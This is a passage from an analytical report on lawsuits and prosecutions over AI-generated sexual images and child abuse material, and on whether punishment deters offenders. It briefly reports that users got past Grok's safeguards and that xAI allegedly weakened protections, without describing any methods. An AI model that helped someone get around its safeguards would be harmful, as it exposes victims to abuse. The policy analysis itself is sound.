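Victims of the shooting have also sued. The family of a university worker who died filed a federal lawsuit on 11 May. In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Civil plaintiffs must prove causation, but not that OpenAI intended the crime. No such case against an AI company had produced a judgment by May.

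Other official inquiries into developers also appear to be civil or regulatory. In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). In August, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into the company and Altman over a data breach (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

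### Virginia and Oregon sue over Grok

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp and related companies over sexual images generated by Grok. SpaceX had bought xAI in February and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia filed in the circuit court in Richmond and Oregon in Multnomah County. Both suits rely on consumer protection statutes, according to the Associated Press report *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (OPB, 2026).

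Virginia mainly claims that the companies misled people about their safeguards. It alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January about stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes, when users could still make such images through a separate app and website. A consumer protection claim concerns what the company told its customers, so the state doesn't have to identify a user who committed a crime or prove that the company meant to help. Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) describes the case as one for the "millions of Virginians" with X accounts who relied on the company's assurances.

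The lawsuit also contains the kind of evidence a criminal prosecutor would want. Virginia says Grok's published system prompt instructed it to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was under age. It alleges that xAI removed safeguards that were standard in the industry and advertised a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, to attract users to a lagging product. The state also argues that by limiting image generation to paying customers after the scandal, the company merely made the images profitable.

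If true, these allegations undermine any claim that the images were an accident. The quoted lines from Grok's prompt are weaker evidence of intent than AlienChat's rewritten prompts, because an instruction to presume good faith does not expressly permit illegal images. A company could say that it wanted to avoid refusing lawful requests. Profit from the images would help show that the company had a stake in them, whereas Lauria had no comparable stake. However, Virginia relies heavily on journalists' reports, and no court has tested its evidence.

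According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), which summarises a Wired article, xAI sent tens of thousands of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the states also allege that many were incomplete and that the centre could not act on them in 90 per cent of cases. This allegation concerns what the company did after it found the material, so it doesn't depend on what the company could have predicted when it released the model.

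Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, a court order against further violations and the surrender of illegal profits. That amount matters only if a court counts many violations, perhaps one for each user misled or each image produced. The state has left the number to be proved at trial. The company says it condemns such content and will pursue those who produce it, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026).

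### xAI's own suit against a user

xAI had already begun to pursue one of them. In July 2026 it sued a user who it says got past Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images (Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026)). The images were allegedly CSAM. This is a civil case, and a company cannot convict anyone by bringing one, though the evidence it collects could interest prosecutors.

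The suit also helps xAI present itself as a victim of misuse. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, an article on the French site Developpez, argues that xAI wants to appear as the neutral supplier of a tool and make the user solely responsible, in case victims sue it later. This motive is the article's inference.

Blaming the user is convincing only where that user had real safeguards to overcome. Virginia alleges that users openly shared ways around Grok's limits and that the company was slow to respond. If so, xAI could fairly blame the first person who found a method, but would have a harder time blaming everyone who used it after the company knew. A court could also find both the user and the company liable, since proving that one person broke the rules does not show whether the rules were adequate.

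## Do these prosecutions deter?

Courts have convicted mainly users and operators of small services, and those convicted are a tiny share of the people misusing generative AI. The prosecutions can substantially reduce the harm only if they deter people who will never be charged.

### Certainty, speed and severity

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described deterrence as a calculation in which a potential offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. If one offender in a hundred receives a five-year sentence, the expected punishment is about eighteen days in prison. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of receiving it would double that figure. Delay also weakens deterrence, because most people worry less about a penalty that is years away.

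Studies of actual behaviour have found that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. The standard source is the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarises that review in *Five Things About Deterrence*, which calls the chance of being caught "a vastly more effective deterrent than even draconian punishment". Nagin later specified in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters, not the severity of what follows. This is plausible for sexual offences in particular, since someone who is arrested can lose their job and family before any court passes sentence.

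*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity, but describes the effects as usually weak. In one study of drug laws, people's perceptions of the risk of drug use explained only about five per cent of the variation in how much they used.

Experiments with swift and certain penalties have had mixed results. In Hawaii, a programme called HOPE jailed drug-using probationers for a few days immediately after every violation. A 2009 trial found that they were less than half as likely to be arrested again as other probationers. A larger trial in four mainland counties, published in 2016, found no significant difference in new arrests.

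Strahler's prosecutors relied on the severity of his 15-year sentence when they said it should warn others. His case is a weaker example of certain and swift punishment. He stayed free for about five months after the first woman complained, and he was sentenced 20 months after her complaint. In the AlienChat case, 32 months passed between the complaint to the authorities and the final judgment.

### How likely is a prosecution?

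American figures for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) allow a rough estimate of the chance of being prosecuted. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the clearing house received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained information that police could act on. NCMEC later excluded these, giving a 2025 total of just over 400,000.

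Many of the remaining reports don't identify a crime committed with AI. It's unclear from about 200,000 of them how AI was involved, and another 12,000 concern abuse images that companies found in their own training data. The state attorneys general's association counts the other 182,000 as actionable. About 145,000 of these involve people using AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt, 30,000 involve people trying to generate new material from a file and a prompt, and 7,000 involve people generating or possessing generated material.

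NBC News counted 36 state and federal prosecutions in 22 states and called them a tiny fraction of the reports. The table is based on the assumptions that all 36 date from 2025 and that each ends in the five-year minimum sentence for producing obscene images of minors.

| Reports in 2025 | Number | Reports for each known case | Expected time in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connected with generative AI | 1.5 million | About 42,000 | 1 hour |
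| Without Amazon's | 400,000 | About 11,000 | 4 hours |
| Actionable | 182,000 | About 5,000 | 9 hours |
| Generating or possessing the material | 7,000 | About 190 | 9 days |

The estimate varies more than two-hundredfold depending on which reports one counts, but it is small in every row. Doubling the sentence to ten years would raise the highest figure to only about nineteen days.

These ratios are a rough guide at best, and several facts make them look too low. One person can cause many reports, and several companies can report the same file. NCMEC's total for all kinds of CSAM fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because it began bundling reports about the same viral item, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. Many of the users are abroad, where American prosecutors have little power over them. Investigations take months or years, so some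 of the 2025 reports may still lead to charges.

Better detection also increases the number of reports, even if crime stays the same. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* attributes part of the rise in reports between 2023 and 2024 to more AI companies sending them, and to companies reporting more kinds of conduct, such as prompts that ask for illegal images.

The true chance of prosecution is probably even lower. Someone who runs a model at home sends nothing to a company that could report it. Companies also fail to identify much of the AI-generated material that does reach them. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled only about 11,000.

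An equivalent ratio can't be calculated for Britain because no national count of AI prosecutions appears to be public. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But some police forces couldn't supply a count of AI prosecutions. Dorset Police (2025), answering a freedom of information request, said its crime records have no marker for AI, so staff had searched the case notes for the word.

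Across online child abuse of all kinds, arrest is much more likely in Britain than the American ratio implies. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility* reports about 1,700 referrals a week and 1,000 arrests a month, or roughly one arrest for every seven referrals. Some of those arrests don't come from referrals, since police also find suspects in other ways. Still, a British user reported by an online service runs a real risk of arrest, whether or not AI made the images.

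The risk of being caught also depends on what an offender does with the images. Anderegg came to the authorities' attention because he allegedly sent some to a teenager, Strahler because he harassed women who knew him, and the Wucheng sellers because a disappointed customer complained. Someone who makes images at home and shows them to nobody faces little risk, whatever the maximum sentence. Prosecution therefore probably deters people who target acquaintances more than it deters anonymous collectors.

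### Why police find the cases hard to build

Investigators complain most about volume. Cassidy Halseth, who commands North Dakota's task force on internet crimes against children, told state legislators that AI had made exploitation faster, easier, and harder to detect and investigate, according to North Dakota Monitor's *AI driving rise in child sexual abuse material cases* (2026). The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse turning up* quotes Drew Evans, head of Minnesota's criminal investigation bureau, as saying that every report deserves attention "but you have to triage". Officers who have to choose will usually put a child in immediate danger first, so makers of wholly invented images are a low priority.

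Realistic images also take up investigators' time, as the government argued in Anderegg's case. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told NBC News that the images make identifying victims extremely difficult. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that evidence of real abuse is computer-generated.

Stanford researchers found in 2024 that many of the reports NCMEC received were incomplete or inaccurate, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Tip line overwhelmed by AI generated child abuse material*. Faranda-Diedrich, the lawyer who handles school deepfake cases, told Michigan Public that police often underestimate the technology because they think of Photoshop and assume that anyone can spot the fake.

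New laws have removed one obstacle to prosecution. In 2024 the district attorney of Ventura County, California, said his office had been unable to prosecute eight cases involving AI-generated material under the law at the time, according to ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading*. California and many other states have since changed their laws. The new offences help with such cases, but they don't give detectives more time or make foreign companies answer written requests.

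South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 replies, or 58 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, which helps police obtain evidence across borders. The Council of Europe invited the country in 2023, but it has not joined.

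### South Korea before and after the 2024 amendment

South Korea offers the best available test of a change in the law. An amendment in force since 16 October 2024 widened the country's deepfake offences and raised the maximum sentence. Police and the media regulator, which reviews videos for removal or blocking, have each published several years of figures.

| Year | Deepfake offences recorded by police | Deepfake videos sent to the regulator |
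|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 160 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 180 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 1,202 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 1,603 (January to October) | 15,808 |
| 2026 | 1,176 (January to October) | 17,378 (January to August) |

The police figures fell by about a quarter between the first ten months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Police credit harsher penalties and a government-wide response (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*). The fall is more impressive because the amendment had widened the offence, which should have raised the count.

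But the regulator's figures, reported in Yonhap's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026), don't support that account. The number of videos up for review fell in 2025, when police cases were still rising, then rebounded in 2026, when police cases fell. If videos keep arriving at the same rate, the 2026 total will be about 26,000, more than in 2024.

Police count offences, mostly after a victim complains, while the regulator counts videos, and one fake can appear on many sites. One possible explanation is that fewer Koreans are making deepfakes of people they know while foreign sites spread more copies of existing ones. The regulator may also be finding more of them. Neither series counts images that nobody discovers.

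If heavier sentences had caused the drop, it would probably have come soon after October 2024, but recorded offences kept rising for another year. The delay fits better with a deterrent effect from the likelihood of arrest, because people take time to see that police make arrests. In the year-long crackdown that began in November 2024, police solved 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake-related offences, or 80 per cent, according to Financial News. That total includes deepfakes that count as child exploitation material.

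Nobody can separate the amendment's effect from the effects of other changes during the same period. Police ran 879 undercover operations in the latest crackdown, and the number they opened was 243 per cent higher than the year before. They arrested 38 people who ran illegal sites and secured about 3.35 billion won ($2.2 million) in proceeds for confiscation. After catching a man in his twenties who made deepfakes to order from photographs of his customers' acquaintances, they also arrested 112 of the customers. A national response centre for digital sex crimes opened in April 2025, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety*, and schools received new teaching materials.

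Other online sex crimes provide a crude comparison. Between the last two crackdowns, deepfake cases fell but illicit filming cases rose from 857 to 1,115, so total online sex crime cases barely changed, from 4,413 to 4,411. The drop in deepfakes was therefore not part of a general decline, though some of it may reflect how police classify cases.

An earlier fall in reports is also easy to misread. Before the police began their first crackdown on 28 August 2024, they received an average of 1.85 deepfake reports a day. The average rose to 12.66 over the next four weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. It was 17.57 in the week of 7 September and 2.86 in late October, according to Yonhap's *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). A report from the time attributed the fall to the arrests.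 A simpler explanation is that the scandal prompted many victims to report old images at once, and the backlog then ran out. The daily average never fell back to its level before the crackdown.

Some offenders were evidently not deterred. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 police arrested a serving officer from a Seoul station who had allegedly made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years. If the allegation is true, he continued after the law changed, although he was better placed than most to know about the change. No court has convicted him.

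Prosecutions may not deter teenagers, because they know too little about the law. Teenagers made up about 62 per cent of deepfake suspects in the crackdown that ended in October 2025, according to The Korea Herald, and 59 per cent in the following one. Cho says many young suspects tell police they didn't realise it was a serious offence. School lessons about the law may therefore deter them more than longer maximum sentences.

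### Other before-and-after evidence

China's campaigns against rumours offer no comparable evidence. The ministry has published arrests for one period, people "apprehended" for another and cases for a third, so its totals can't be compared over time. It has published only one count of AI cases, for the first half of 2026. Labelling duties began in September 2025 and higher fines in January 2026, so even a clear fall in AI rumours would have several possible causes.

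British counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material are rising, but unevenly. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 images in the first six months of 2026.

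The fall in images in 2025 and the rise in 2026 do not show whether Hugh Nelson's eighteen-year sentence, passed in October 2024, deterred offenders. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the totals depend partly on where its analysts look. Image generators also became better and cheaper throughout the period, so prosecutions may have prevented some offences without reversing the trend.

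The number of people using AI to view or make abuse images also appears to have grown. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, saw it double in a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The charity's figure presumably covers only people who came to its attention, and some of them may have sought help because they feared arrest.

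No published study appears to have measured whether closing a nudify site reduces the number of fakes. Koltai, the Bellingcat researcher, compares the trade to a hydra because other services are ready to replace any site that closes. A useful study would track visits to all such sites before and after one closes.

### How companies responded

Companies should be easier to deter than anonymous users because they have offices, bank accounts and staff who can go to prison, and their lawyers read new laws. They reacted quickly in 2026, but in the best-known examples a criminal case was not the obvious cause.

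X restricted Grok's editing of real people's photographs on 14 January, about two weeks after the flood of sexualised images began. By then French prosecutors had added the images to their criminal investigation, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an inquiry that could end in a large fine, and newspapers around the world had covered the story. All this happened within a few days, so we can't tell from the order of events which pressure mattered most. The search of X's Paris offices can't have been the reason, because it came almost three weeks after the restriction.

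The French investigation had covered Grok's output since November, but xAI was still not cautious enough to prevent the sexualised images a month later. X may have thought a conviction unlikely, whereas a company loses users on the day a national block begins. The evidence therefore suggests that regulation and publicity influenced the company more than the criminal case did, though the threat of prosecution may have added to the pressure.

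If Virginia's allegations about the gaps in the restrictions are right, the pressure changed what the company said more than what its product did.

The cause is clearer in China, where ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew AI companion services to comply with a regulation that took effect on 15 July 2026. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that the rule bans content that emotionally manipulates users into questionable decisions, or that may trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. Services must warn users against relying on them too much and can't aim to replace social interaction.

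AlienChat's operators had received prison sentences ten months earlier, which gave the companies reason to be careful, but they withdrew when the regulation took effect, not when the verdict was issued. The AlienChat case was about obscene text, while the regulation is about emotional dependence. Experts whom Fu interviewed linked the regulation to suicides in the United States among young people who had used AI companions, and many Chinese users suspected that the government wanted to raise the birth rate.

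Civil and regulatory action has also influenced smaller companies, including the nudify sites that closed or withdrew after San Francisco's lawsuit and the Australian regulator's warning. A warning to a named company is almost certain to reach it, and a regulator can follow up within weeks. Deterrence research would predict that both the certainty and the speed help.

### Should the law punish whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply?

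These responses support an idea from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. A company that runs an image generator can install one filter for all its customers, while police have to find the customers one by one. Korean officers had to identify 112 people who bought from a single deepfake seller. AlienChat's operators could have prevented much of the harm at no cost by leaving the model's restrictions in place.

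In a poll published by the IWF in March 2026, 82 per cent of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

Calabresi, however, was writing about who should pay, not who should go to prison, and a company that could cheaply prevent a crime does not necessarily intend it. His argument therefore supports requiring companies to install safeguards, and fining those that don't, more than it supports treating a company as its customer's accomplice. It can justify prison for people who knowingly remove safeguards, but ordinary rules on intent already do that.

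Critics object that companies would block too much. A firm that faces a penalty for producing an illegal image, but none for refusing a lawful request, has good reason to refuse whenever it is unsure. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule creates the same incentive for platforms. No study appears to have measured how much lawful material AI companies refuse to produce for fear of liability.

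Useful services may also disappear. The Chinese regulation targeted manipulation and dependence, but the three companies withdrew their companion services instead of changing them to comply. One user told Fu that she had cried for days after losing a companion with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words. Another had used AI for support when she moved to a new city and knew nobody her own age. ByteDance did direct its customers to another of its apps.

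Punishing companies could even discourage them from looking for abuse. NCMEC depends heavily on companies that search their own services and report what they find. If prosecutors used those reports to prove that a company knew about the abuse, the company's lawyers might advise it to search less. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting companies that report promptly and fix the problem, while still punishing those that do nothing.

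The hardest objection to answer is that users will move to open-weight models, which they can run at home without filters. Developers can remove abuse images from the training data before releasing such a model, but they can't control it afterwards. Someone who collects abuse images and knows how to install software would probably switch, and would then be harder to detect because no company would see the prompts.

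That objection is weaker for casual users. Koltai recalls that at first people had to learn to install the software on their own machines, whereas now they can type a prompt into a website. If the websites became harder to use, some people would go back to installing software, but many of the 14-year-olds who use a cheap app to make fake nude images of classmates probably wouldn't bother.
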